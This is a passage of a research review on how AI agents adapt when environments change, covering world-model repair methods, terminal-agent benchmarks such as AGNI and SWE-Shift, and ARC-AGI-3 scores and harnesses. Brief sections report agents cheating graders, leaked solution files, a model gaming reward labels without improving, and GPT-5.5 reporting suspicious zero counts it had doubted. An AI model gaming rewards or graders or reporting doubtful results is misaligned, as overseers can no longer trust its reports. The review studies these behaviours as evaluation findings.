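| A coffee pod is in a closed drawer | 7 | 682 seconds | 0 | Over 7 hours |

The drawer task was the hardest, partly because it required two new actions, opening the drawer and taking out the pod. The language model also failed three times on this task, so its suggestions are not fully reliable, although Lu and colleagues write that the method identified the missing actions in all four tasks.

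These times cover only identifying the missing action, which favors the language model because it just has to describe the right action, while the exploring agent has to physically reach a useful state. The robot must then learn the movement, and the method waits 200,000 steps between eliminations of reward functions. Once trained, the agents succeeded more than 90% of the time on most of the new actions. On every action, they did significantly better than agents rewarded only for completed effects.

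The language model therefore supplies what exploration lacked, a good guess about what to try and a reward for getting closer to it. Both depend on the new object being familiar to the language model, which is why Lu and colleagues chose common objects. A drawer is new to the planner, but the language model's training data contain many descriptions of drawers, so these results don't show how well the method would handle an object or a rule that is new to both the planner and the language model.

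### Repairing the policy directly

An agent can also make local repairs without a world model. NAPPING, the component that helped both networks in NovPhy, leaves the trained network unchanged and overrides its actions in situations where they have started to fail. *Rapid Open-World Adaptation by Adaptation Principles Learning* (Xue, Nikonova and colleagues, 2023) describes each override as a rule that replaces action x with action y in a particular kind of situation.

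NAPPING compares states using the network's internal representation, in which states that call for similar actions should lie close together. When an action first scores badly, NAPPING treats it as failing everywhere. It tries the alternatives one by one and discards those that score badly. If a replacement later fails in another state, NAPPING divides the region where it applied in two, assigning each state to the nearest recorded failure, and searches for a new action in the new part.

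In CartPole, Xue and colleagues changed gravity, the masses, the pole length and the pushing force all at once, setting each to a random value between a tenth and ten times its normal value. Over 5,000 trials per agent, the median reward of PPO with NAPPING returned to the maximum of 200 in fewer than ten episodes. Ordinary continued training showed no adaptation over the 40 episodes after the change. NAPPING still failed in some trials, when gravity was very high, the pole very short or the push very weak. Some of those settings may be impossible for any agent.

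CartPole suits this method because the effects of a bad push are visible almost immediately. In DoorKey, the agent fails at the door but has to change its earlier choice of which key to fetch. NAPPING could learn to stop toggling at the door, but it would not learn to change the choice of key unless its score also penalised picking up the yellow one. A world model can connect the failure to that choice because it predicts the whole sequence from key to door to goal.

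### Who chooses the vocabulary?

The main objection to explicit models is that designers choose the terms in which an agent can describe a change, so a good result may partly reflect their foresight. The systems differ in how much they leave open:

| System | What it can revise | What designers supply |
|---|---|---|
| WorldCloner | The conditions and effects of any rule | Symbolic features such as colour, position and whether a door is locked |
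| HYDRA | Selected quantities in its model, and the order of its tasks | The model, the repairable quantities and the thresholds |
| RAPid-Learn | Its set of actions, by learning new ones | Known objects, terms for describing states, and the preconditions and effects of known actions |
| Lu and colleagues' hybrid | Its set of actions, with suggestions from a language model | Terms for describing states, known actions, and a way to detect and classify new objects |
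| NAPPING | The action chosen in a region of states | A scoring function and a threshold for each task |

In CartPole, a term missing from the agent's model can prevent a repair. Suppose the agent can revise the model's values for gravity, the masses and the strength of its pushes. Whatever values it chooses, the model will predict that left and right pushes have mirror-image effects. A steady wind from one side breaks that symmetry, so no combination of values can reproduce its effect. This kind of change hurt the one-step planner of Boult and colleagues.

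A small set of features can describe many changes. WorldCloner has no built-in rule about swapped keys, but its features include the colours of objects and the states of doors, which can express a rule for any combination of key and door. This works well in MiniGrid, where a short list of features covers nearly everything that matters. Even there, it fails if the door now opens only after the agent has stepped on a particular square, because the features don't record where the agent has been. WorldCloner's format allows several effects with different probabilities for the same state and action, so it could represent the lock as unreliable. That would help somewhat, because the agent would keep trying the door, but it would not lead the agent to the square.

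Another reply is that the agent can extend its vocabulary. A language model can name actions that nobody listed, as in the drawer task. But Lu and colleagues assume that the existing terms for describing states are sufficient. Their robot already has a term for whether a container is open, and it can recognise that a drawer is a container. They leave inventing new terms to future work, and their simulator gives the robot correct information about the state of every object. *SCOPE* (Zhan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) goes further towards an open vocabulary. Symbolic descriptions built from perception are often incomplete, and *SCOPE* uses feedback from executing plans to fill the gaps. It reports more complete descriptions and more successful plans after disturbances. This weakens the claim that designers must fix every symbol in advance, though filling in a missing object or relation is easier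 than inventing a concept for an unfamiliar kind of cause.

NAPPING does not need a vocabulary of causes, which Xue and colleagues present as its main advantage over HYDRA and RAPid-Learn. But its designers still define what counts as a bad action in each task. In Angry Birds, a shot is bad if it destroys no pigs, so NAPPING would reject a shot that only clears the way for the next one. Xue and colleagues suggest that a learned value function could replace the hand-written score, but that function could also be out of date after a novelty.

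The objection is most serious for an agent that relies entirely on its model. If WorldCloner's rules can't express a change, it would lose much of the benefit of simulated practice, and false simulations could slow it down, but it could still recover by learning from real experience, because 60% of its policy's training data come from the environment. HYDRA's repair search has no such fallback, so if none of the quantities it can repair explain what happened, the agent has to plan with a model that is still wrong.

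## Do language-model agents adapt when the environment of a familiar task changes?

A language model isn't restricted, as HYDRA is, to revising quantities that its engineers listed. Its training text describes a vast range of tools, errors and workarounds, so it could in principle explain almost any change and then try something else. A language-model agent consists of the model and a harness, the software that feeds the model observations, keeps its memory and executes its actions. The model's weights usually stay fixed while it works, so the agent can adapt only by using what it has read and written so far, much as agents trained by meta-reinforcement learning do.

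*When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test of this ability. It studies terminal agents, which type commands into a Linux computer to do jobs such as starting a server or counting errors in log files. Each task has an instruction I, a software environment E and a grading program G that checks at the end whether the agent succeeded. A novelty changes only E, and the agent is not told about the change.

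### Breaking an assumption

Suppose an agent completes a task by writing a file to the directory /workspace. The instruction doesn't say that the directory is writable, but the agent's commands work only if it is. If the directory becomes read-only, the same commands fail, though the task is still solvable, for instance by restoring write access first.

A random change to a computer would usually make no difference to the task or else make it impossible. Singh and colleagues therefore built AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection), a program that works backwards from successful runs. One model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, does all the work:

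1. It attempts the original task eight times. AGNI keeps the task only if at least one attempt succeeds.
2. It reads the attempts and lists what they took for granted, such as which files exist, which commands work, what the agent has permission to do, and how programs behave.
3. It proposes changes that would each break one of these assumptions.
4. It edits the environment and writes a new reference solution. The new solution must pass the grader, and the old one must fail.
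5. It attempts the altered task eight times. At least one attempt must succeed, every success must involve a real response to the change, and no attempt may try to cheat the grader.

This produced 345 test pairs of original and altered tasks from three existing sets: Endless Terminals (140 pairs), TB-Lite (118) and Terminal-Bench 2 (87).

The measures use three single-attempt success rates: P(base) on the original task, P(novel) on the altered task, and P(disc) on the altered task when the instruction discloses the change but not how to deal with it.

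Adaptation gap = P(base) − P(novel)

Disclosure gain = P(disc) − P(novel)

Recovery fraction = disclosure gain ÷ adaptation gap

If an agent solves 90% of the original tasks, 60% of the altered ones, and 80% of the altered ones after disclosure, its adaptation gap is 30 percentage points, its disclosure gain is 20 percentage points, and its recovery fraction is two-thirds.

### The losses, and who loses most

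Singh and colleagues tested seven models with the same harness, giving each five attempts per task. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Model | Endless Terminals, original | Altered | TB-Lite, original | Altered | Terminal-Bench 2, original | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 | 74.5 | 93.2 | 71.7 | 88.8 | 79.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 | 61.9 | 65.0 | 39.5 | 75.9 | 46.6 |
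| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 | 74.7 | 83.6 | 58.3 | 73.8 | 61.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 | 74.2 | 70.2 | 49.3 | 66.0 | 54.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 | 29.4 | 52.7 | 17.6 | 28.0 | 13.3 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 | 35.5 | 48.3 | 16.6 | 40.0 | 16.6 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 | 23.6 | 32.4 | 10.3 | 21.1 | 6.9 |
| Average | 84.1 | 53.4 | 63.6 | 37.6 | 56.2 | 39.8 |

Every model did worse on the altered tasks in all three sets. The average gap was 30.7 points on Endless Terminals, 26.0 on TB-Lite and 16.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.

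A high score on the original tasks did not guarantee a high score on the altered ones. On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.4-mini scored slightly higher than Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the original tasks but more than 12 points lower than both on the altered ones. GPT-OSS-120B went from about seven points above Grok-4.20 to six below. GPT-5.5 had the highest score on the original tasks, but its lead over Kimi-2.6 disappeared on the altered ones.

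The gap alone can understate the loss for a model whose original success rate was low. On Terminal-Bench 2, Mistral-Large-3 and Kimi-2.6 have similar gaps of 14.3 and 12.4 points, but Mistral-Large-3's success rate fell by two-thirds and Kimi-2.6's by only a sixth. The reversals on Endless Terminals remain when losses are calculated as a share of the original score.

The changes were mostly relevant to other models too, even though the assumptions came from GPT-5.5's own runs and those models may work differently. Depending on the model and the set, 90.7% to 99.0% of attempts at altered tasks touched the changed component, and at most 2.7% of successful attempts avoided it.

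### Noticing, diagnosing, revising

Disclosing the change recovered 71.7% of the gap on Endless Terminals on average, and between 59.2% and 82.1% for individual models. Most of the lost success was therefore within the models' abilities once they knew what had changed, and the rest of the gap reflects tasks that are harder even with that knowledge. But disclosure gives the agent more than a fact it could have found for itself, because it also identifies which unusual feature of the computer matters to the task before the agent has committed to a plan.

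Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label each step of the attempts on Endless Terminals to find where agents fail when faced with undisclosed changes. An agent recognises a change when it treats the evidence as unexpected, diagnoses the change when it identifies the new condition well enough to explain the problem, and revises its strategy when a different method gets past the obstacle.

| Share of attempts that reached each stage | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
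|---|---|---|
| Recognised | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| Diagnosed | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Revised | 77.5% | 47.1% |

Grok-4.20 and GPT-5.5 recognised changes about equally often, but Grok-4.20's revision rate was 33 points lower than its recognition rate, while GPT-5.5's was only three points lower. In 40.7% of its attempts, Grok-4.20 repeated a method that had already failed, compared with 9.8% for GPT-5.5. For every model, a revision was more likely to lead to success if a diagnosis came first. For Grok-4.20, 64% of revisions that followed a diagnosis led to success, compared with only 20% of those that did not.

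In one TB-Lite task, the agent had to start a server. The usual command for keeping a program running in the background, nohup, had been replaced by a script that would not launch the server. In one run, GPT-5.4-mini read the log, identified nohup as the obstacle and started the server without it. In another, it kept using nohup and never got the server running.

Singh and colleagues conclude that agents often encounter evidence of a change but fail to diagnose its cause. This conclusion fits Grok-4.20 better than GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 failed 25.5% of its attempts on these tasks and did not recognise the change in 19.4% of attempts, so most of its failures probably began with missing the change.

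Some changes are easy to miss because no command fails. In another TB-Lite task, the agent had to count the log-file lines that contained words such as ERROR. The altered files used a different text encoding, which put a zero byte between the letters, so an ordinary search found nothing. In one run, GPT-5.5 noticed that the zero counts were suspicious, but it repeated the search and reported zeros anyway. GPT-5.4-mini inspected the bytes, decoded the files and got the right counts. In DoorKey, a missing reward would signal that something was wrong, but a terminal agent gets its grade only after declaring the task finished, so it has to check its own work to discover a silent failure.

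Of the three models that Singh and colleagues tested at several reasoning settings, two did better with more reasoning between commands. The table shows success rates on the altered tasks in Endless Terminals, with the adaptation gap in brackets.

| Model | No reasoning | Low effort | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | Not tested | 41.5 (44.0) | 53.8 (37.6) | 61.9 (32.6) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Not tested | 22.2 (52.8) | 29.4 (49.2) | 35.3 (48.9) |
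| Kimi-2.6 | 65.5 (17.6) | 72.7 (17.4) | 74.7 (18.0) | 70.8 (21.0) |

These results complicate the comparison between GPT-5.5, which ran at high effort, and Grok-4.20, which ran without reasoning. Some of their difference in diagnosis may come from that setting. But reasoning can't fully explain good adaptation, since DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 74.2% of the altered tasks without it, and Kimi-2.6 without reasoning had a smaller gap than GPT-5.4-mini at its highest setting.

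### Training on altered tasks

Singh and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 8,000 Endless Terminals tasks that did not overlap with the test tasks. They used two reinforcement learning methods. GRPO compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces the better ones. ECHO also trains the model to predict what the terminal will print, which gives it a kind of world model.

In some runs, altered tasks from AGNI replaced half of the training tasks. The altered tasks were variants either of the ordinary tasks in the same training set ("paired") or of different tasks ("unpaired"). The last column of the table is the altered score divided by the original score.

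| Training | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Gap | Altered ÷ original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3 | 7.1 | 29.2 | 0.20 |
| GRPO, ordinary tasks | 56.9 | 11.1 | 45.8 | 0.20 |
| ECHO, ordinary tasks | 68.7 | 26.3 | 42.4 | 0.38 |
| GRPO, half altered, unpaired | 56.2 | 27.6 | 28.6 | 0.49 |
| GRPO, half altered, paired | 59.8 | 29.5 | 30.4 | 0.49 |
| GRPO, paired, with labelled actions | 64.3 | 37.9 | 26.4 | 0.59 |

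Ordinary training raised scores on both the original and altered tasks but widened the gap between them. With GRPO, the ratio between the two scores stayed at 0.20, so the model lost the same proportion of its successes as before, and the gap widened because it had more successes on the original tasks. Training on altered tasks more than doubled the ratio, with little or no drop in the score on original tasks.

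ECHO reached nearly the same score on altered tasks without any altered tasks in training. A model that has learned to predict the terminal's output may more easily detect when that output is wrong, although the experiment doesn't test this explanation. All the runs trained on altered tasks used GRPO, so it is also unknown whether combining such tasks with ECHO would help more than either alone.

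In the last row, the model had to label each command as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. The labels helped even when Singh and colleagues added them only after training, raising the score on altered tasks from 29.5% to 32.6%. Rewarding particular behaviours directly was less successful. One scheme rewarded new fixes when the model had followed a failure with a diagnosis or revision label. The share of failures followed by such a label within two commands rose from 31.5% to 88.2%, but the share of commands that failed also rose, from 17.0% to 41.2%, and success on altered tasks fell to 25.1%. The model had learned to produce the labels and extra attempts without getting better at solving the problem.

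The improvement carried over only weakly to harder tasks. On altered TB-Lite tasks, Qwen3-8B scored 2.7% with ordinary GRPO and 5.0% with paired training. The same change in training raised Qwen3-14B from 2.9% to 5.5% on those tasks, and from 24.6% to 35.5% on Endless Terminals. AGNI produced both the training changes and the test changes, much as the Adaptive Agent's new tasks came from the generator it had trained on. The results therefore don't show how the models would handle a kind of change that AGNI never makes.

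### What the gap can't estimate

AGNI discards every change that leaves the reference solution working, which presumably excludes most real software updates. Its average gap of 30.7 points therefore probably overstates how much updates to real computers would lower an agent's performance. If 5% of updates broke something the agent relied on, each of those lowered its performance by 30.7 points, and the rest had no effect, the average loss over all updates would be about 1.5 points.

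AGNI also discards changes that GPT-5.5 failed to overcome in eight attempts, so the hardest ones are missing. This filter probably favours GPT-5.5 over the other models, but the changes target GPT-5.5's own habits, which puts it at a disadvantage. Singh and colleagues also selected the final pairs to cover a range of difficulty, which they measured with two smaller models. The average gap therefore depends partly on how many difficult changes they chose to include.

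GPT-5.5 rated 72% of the changes at 4 or 5 out of 5 for plausibility, meaning that they resemble known failures or configuration changes. The ratings support the claim that such changes occur, but they don't measure how often. The changes are also less novel to a language model than swapped keys are to an agent trained in DoorKey, because the model has probably read about read-only directories and text encodings many times. AGNI tests whether the model gives up a usual assumption when the evidence is against it, which is easier than learning a rule that appears nowhere in its training data.

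Each attempt is also short, at most 32 turns, and starts afresh, so an agent can't use what it learned in a failed one. Singh and colleagues didn't test people on the altered tasks, and they didn't test agents on very long tasks or on several changes at once.

### Opportunities that agents pass up

All of AGNI's changes put an obstacle in the agent's way. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) instead placed a complete solution to the task in the environment. NovGrid would class this as a shortcut, because the old behaviour still works and the agent doesn't have to reconsider it. In two of their benchmarks, the solution was a file called solution.sh in the agent's working directory. In the third, AppWorld, it was a command described in its documentation as one that "returns the complete solution to this task".

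| Benchmark | Attempts in which the agent saw the solution | Attempts in which it opened or used it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench (repairing software) | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld (everyday tasks in simulated apps) | Over 90% | Under 7% |

The ranges cover three models. GPT-OSS-120B saw the AppWorld documentation in 97.5% of attempts and called the command in 0.5%.

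Most agents that saw a leaked solution and did not use it seem to have failed to see the file as relevant. Ignoring it could also be good behaviour, since a well-trained agent might suspect a trap or regard using the file as cheating, and AGNI itself rejects changes if an attempt cheats. Engländer and colleagues had GLM-4.7 classify these attempts, both its own and GPT-OSS-120B's. It found none in which the agent rejected the solution out of suspicion, and few in which the agent said it preferred its own approach. On SWE-Bench, more than 96% of the attempts never mentioned the solution. This evidence is limited to what the agents wrote down.

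The agents could use the solution file when something drew their attention to it. Prompting GPT-OSS-120B to reflect on its observations when it first saw the file raised use on Terminal-Bench from 37% to 53%, and instructing it to find and run the file raised use to 95%. More reasoning also increased use, from 11% at low effort to 37% at high effort. Giving the agent a dedicated file editor reduced use. In one harness, the editor raised success on SWE-Bench from 46.9% to 50.9% but cut use of the solution from 17.4% to 11.3%, perhaps because the agent began editing before looking around.

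The contrast with AGNI fits the distinction between barriers and shortcuts. Even Grok-4.20, which adapted poorly, recognised about 80% of AGNI's obstacles, but many of these produced an error message or a visibly wrong result, and a helpful file produces neither. The comparison is loose because the tasks and most of the models differ, and because a leaked solution is stranger than most real opportunities.

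Engländer and colleagues also tried to train agents to use what they found. They fine-tuned models on three kinds of examples, in which the agent began with exploratory steps, files disappeared and returned partway through, or the agent had to recover from misleading turns. None of these made agents use the solution more often. Singh's results may be better because of reinforcement learning, or because an agent blocked by an obstacle can't earn any reward until it responds.

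### A grid game that keeps shifting

*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) tests language models in a world much like MiniGrid. The agent must collect three key fragments and leave through a door, and it sees only a 5×5 window around itself. Some tiles follow undisclosed rules. The agent's observations may be wrong, hazards spread, and the reliability and cost of actions can change every 25 steps. Every 50 steps the environment moves the agent to another tile, and at step 100 the agent's abilities get worse.

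| Model | Success on a 6×6 grid | 8×8 | 10×10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 40% | 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% | 22% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% | 28% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% | 42% | 32% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 0% | 0% |

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka emphasise that the rankings are unstable and that weaker models can beat stronger ones, but their data hardly support this. With 50 games per grid size, a success rate of 40% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so chance could account for most of the changes in rank. Their tests of single factors used only five games per setting, where one extra win adds 20 points. In those tests, GPT-5.2 won nearly every game when the game moved it to another tile every ten steps, a surprising result that needs many more games before anyone tries to explain it. By comparison, AGNI's ranking reversals are based on 700 attempts per model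 on Endless Terminals.

The game is also a weaker test of adaptation than its list of disruptions suggests. The main results include no comparison with an undisturbed version, so they don't show how much the changes reduced success. Successful games with the four stronger models lasted between 23 and 85 steps on average, so most ended before the agent's abilities changed at step 100. The prompt also warned the models that the world might change. The low scores do show that the models struggled with a small, noisy and partly hidden world, however much the changes contributed.

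### Newer models and changes during the task

In AGNI, the change is in place before the agent starts. In *SWE-Shift*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced changes while coding agents were working. They let an agent begin a software task, saved its state, and continued from that point twice, once with a change and once without. For example, a colleague might edit the same code, or a tool might start requiring a different format. Both continuations share the same history, so a difference between them is easier to attribute to the change. They tested 17 systems on 120 scenarios, introducing the change at nine different points in each.

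| System | Success without a change | Success with a change | Share of successes kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67% | 25% | 30% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62% | 18% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 54% | 16% | 27% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46% | 13% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 21% | 8% | 35% |

The last column shows how often an agent that succeeded without a change also succeeded with one. GPT-6 Astra had the highest success rate in both conditions, but the much weaker Kimi-K2.6 kept the largest share of its successes. The strongest systems did worse when the change came late. GPT-6 Astra's rate of success in both continuations was 20 percentage points lower when the change came at one of the last three positions than at one of the first three.

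These losses are far larger than GPT-5.5's in AGNI, even though some of the models are newer. The scoring probably explains much of the difference. An agent in *SWE-Shift* has to pass every check that applies after the change, and these can include requirements that the original tests never covered. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol fixed the original problem and passed all 39 original tests, but it had removed a feature that a colleague added during the task, a real failure that an ordinary benchmark would have missed. However, the extra requirements can make the changed task harder to pass as well as different.

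None of the 17 systems succeeded in both continuations even once for two of the 12 kinds of change: a changed tool or session, and outdated evidence. Huang and colleagues required every scenario to have a valid solution, but the zero scores could still reflect either a weakness the systems share or checks that are too strict.

Minor changes to tools may be easier to handle outside the model. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) tested harmless changes such as renamed fields, outdated examples and unneeded tools. On the main model, an automatic validator could detect 65 of the 67 remaining failures across two benchmarks, and repairs at run time recovered lost performance without retraining. A harness can therefore catch some changes that the model misses, provided its designers know what a valid command looks like.

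*SWE-Shift* measures how much worse an agent performs when a task it could otherwise do changes. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents learn hidden rules that later change without notice. The agent sees cases, such as loan applications or patient readings, each described by a set of numbers, and chooses one of four actions. It can run its own experiments to work out which numbers matter. Partway through, one relevant number stops mattering, another takes its place, and a third reverses its effect. On a scale where random choices score 0 and perfect ones 100, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 67.3 and GPT-6 Sol 61.9, the two best results among eight models.

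Removing the change raised scores by only 6.2 points on average. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gained 14.7 points, but GPT-6 Sol barely improved. Wang and colleagues infer that GPT-6 Sol already adapts nearly as well as its understanding of the fixed rules allows. However, it correctly identified only 48% of what had changed, so the changes may have been mild enough to have little effect on its score. Either way, most of its shortfall came from failing to learn the rules fully. Letting the agents keep the evidence from earlier cases raised scores more than removing the change did, by 9.4 points on average.

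## What do ARC-AGI-3 scores show about learning unfamiliar environments?

In the tests with altered software tasks, agents often failed because they kept doing what normally works. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small video games for which players have no usual approach to rely on. The games come without instructions, so a player has to discover what the controls do, what the rules are and what counts as winning. The ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026 as the successor to two sets of static puzzles.

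ARC-AGI-3 tests how an agent handles a new environment rather than a change in a known one, so the agent has no trained habits for that game to unlearn. Moving through a game's levels is closer to adapting to novelty, because later levels add elements that the agent may not understand from earlier ones.

### The games and their human testers

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes games played on a grid of 64×64 cells in up to 16 colours, with one move per turn. Depending on the game, the moves include up to five keys, an undo and a click on any cell. Nothing changes between turns, so fast reactions don't help. The designers excluded letters, numbers and recognisable pictures, and let the games rely only on very basic knowledge, such as that objects persist, things fall and some things pursue goals. They also considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and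 was less than half as long as two separate programs.

There are three sets of games:

- Anyone can play the 25 public games, which are easier than the others.
- ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 semi-private games. These run through the developers' own servers, so there is a small risk of leaks.
- The other 55 games are fully private and serve for a yearly competition.

The private games mostly use different mechanics from the public ones. To show that a public score proves little, the foundation released a program that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

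Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them completed. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that each game had people who solved it, not that a typical person can solve them all. OpenAI estimates from the published logs that the average tester would score 48%.

### Counting moves

The score depends only on moves in the game, so reasoning and simulation are free. For each completed level, let a be the agent's number of moves and h the human baseline, which is roughly the median among the testers who completed that level. In the April 2026 revision of the paper, the level score is

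S = min(1.15, h ÷ a)²

If the baseline is 10 moves and the agent takes 20, it scores (10 ÷ 20)² = 25%. If it takes 100 moves, it scores 1%. An agent that takes 8 moves reaches the cap. The formula then gives 1.15² = 132%, though the maximum in the accompanying text is 115%. The discrepancy affects only how much one very efficient level can offset an inefficient one.

A game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number, with unfinished levels counted as zero. The score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. In a five-level game, completing only the first three levels earns at most (1 + 2 + 3) ÷ 15 = 40%. The benchmark score is the unweighted average of all game scores.

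Agents that perform very differently can get the same score. An agent that matches the baseline on the first three of five levels and then gets stuck scores 40%, and so does one that finishes all five but needs 58% more moves than the baseline on each.

This scoring matches the view of Langley and of Holder and colleagues that an agent should learn from limited experience. The PPO agent that needed about 300,000 steps to relearn DoorKey would score close to zero on such a scale.

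### Verified scores, March to September 2026

The table shows scores on the semi-private games.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

Opus 4.6 had the best score when ARC-AGI-3 came out. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives Opus 4.7 only 0.18%, so newer models did not at first score higher. Scores began to rise with GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rise took only a few months.

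According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September, Astra needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels. But the run that scored 99.9% was expensive, costing $18,817, or about $340 per game, while people who completed a game typically took about eight minutes.

By November, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #195*. ARC Prize does not appear to have published scores for either model, and the Provider Adapter result is already close to the maximum score.

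The yearly competition uses the fully private games, and entrants must publish their code to receive prize money. ARC Prize (2026) awarded the first interim prize to Tufa Labs for The Duck, a small open-source language model that plays by writing and running Python programs. The foundation announced the final results on 4 December. The runner-up's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), reports second place among 4,923 teams, 1.40 percentage points behind the winner and 11.86 ahead of third. The release doesn't include the scores, so these margins don't show how open systems compare with Astra.

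### What the agent may remember

Part of the rise comes from the harness. ARC Prize's official harness gives every model the same short prompt and no tools. Each visible reply carries over to the next turn, so the model can leave itself notes.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) identified two ways this harness caused GPT-5.6 Sol to lose information. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. It also deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. One picture of the grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the history holds at most 42 pictures.

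OpenAI changed both settings to retain the model's earlier reasoning and to summarise old history instead of deleting it (compaction). Together, these changes raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as much output. An increase this large is plausible because a model with fixed weights loses what it has learned about a game when the harness deletes the text that records it.

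The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% on the public games with Opus 5's 30.2% on the harder semi-private games. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. If that ratio held under the new settings, 38.3% would correspond to about 22% on the semi-private games, below Opus 5's score.

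ARC Prize replied that its official scores exclude provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. Its co-founder, François Chollet, objects to harnesses that people built for the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format, but he accepts general settings that every customer of an API can use. He acknowledged that using different settings for different providers creates a parity problem, but he considers it tolerable if the settings and costs are clearly reported.

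Astra's results follow this compromise and include scores from both the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and uses compaction.

| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Cost | Provider Adapter: score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
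| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

With the Standard harness, more reasoning adds 24 points and lowers the cost, because the model needs fewer moves. With the Provider Adapter, more reasoning makes no clear difference to the score. Astra can evidently work out the games with moderate effort if it doesn't have to keep reconstructing what it has already learned. The 99.9% score is the better guide to what customers can get from the model, while 62.7% is the fairer figure to compare with earlier models. That figure is still up from 0.5% in under six months, so the harness can't explain all of the improvement.

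ARC Prize's stronger case against harnesses built for the benchmark comes from a test it ran before the launch. It hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on the whole public set. One harness, from a team at Duke University, let the model search the record of its moves with Python code. It raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87 but left it at 0% on another game, BP35. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that success on games the designers have seen doesn't carry over to unseen ones. But the paper lists the researchers' three games as LS20, FT09 and VC33, so unless they knew the TR87 variant from somewhere else, both games were new to them, and the harness worked almost perfectly on one. In that case, the example shows only that a harness can help greatly with some games and not at all with others.

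### Writing the rules down as a program

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, go further than retaining the model's thoughts. Their harness has the language model write its understanding of the game as a program P. Given the program's internal state z, the present picture o and a move a, P predicts the next picture and updates the state. Like the symbolic world models of WorldCloner and HYDRA, it makes the agent's beliefs explicit, but the model invents the terms itself. Schema works in four steps:

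1. The model writes or revises P. The program says which objects are on the grid and what each move does to them.
2. The harness replays every recorded move through P and reports each wrong prediction. P passes only if there are none.
3. The model sets a target, such as finishing the level or testing an unexplained object. A search procedure then looks for a sequence of moves that reaches it inside P, which costs no moves in the real game.
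4. The harness carries out the plan one move at a time. At the first wrong prediction, it cancels the rest of the plan and returns control to the model.

Zeng and colleagues tested Schema on the 25 public games. They compared it with Claude Code and Codex, the standard coding harnesses for these models, which also let a model keep notes and run code.

| Model | Coding harness | Schema |
|---|---|---|
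| Claude Fable 5 | 58.7% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | 62.3% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra-high effort | 57.4% | 91.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.4% | 86.1% |

With the official harness, the same four configurations scored between 1.2% and 20.2%, so ordinary coding tools account for a large part of the improvement. With Schema, Fable 5 finished all 183 levels using 57% as many moves as the human baseline.

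Zeng and colleagues removed parts of Schema one at a time to find out which ones matter. They used Opus 4.8 on the ten games with the longest human baselines and allowed 2,000 moves per game.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete Schema | 72.9% |
| No replay of past moves | 62.3% |
| No search for plans | 59.2% |
| Notes in prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No check of predictions while acting | 52.4% |

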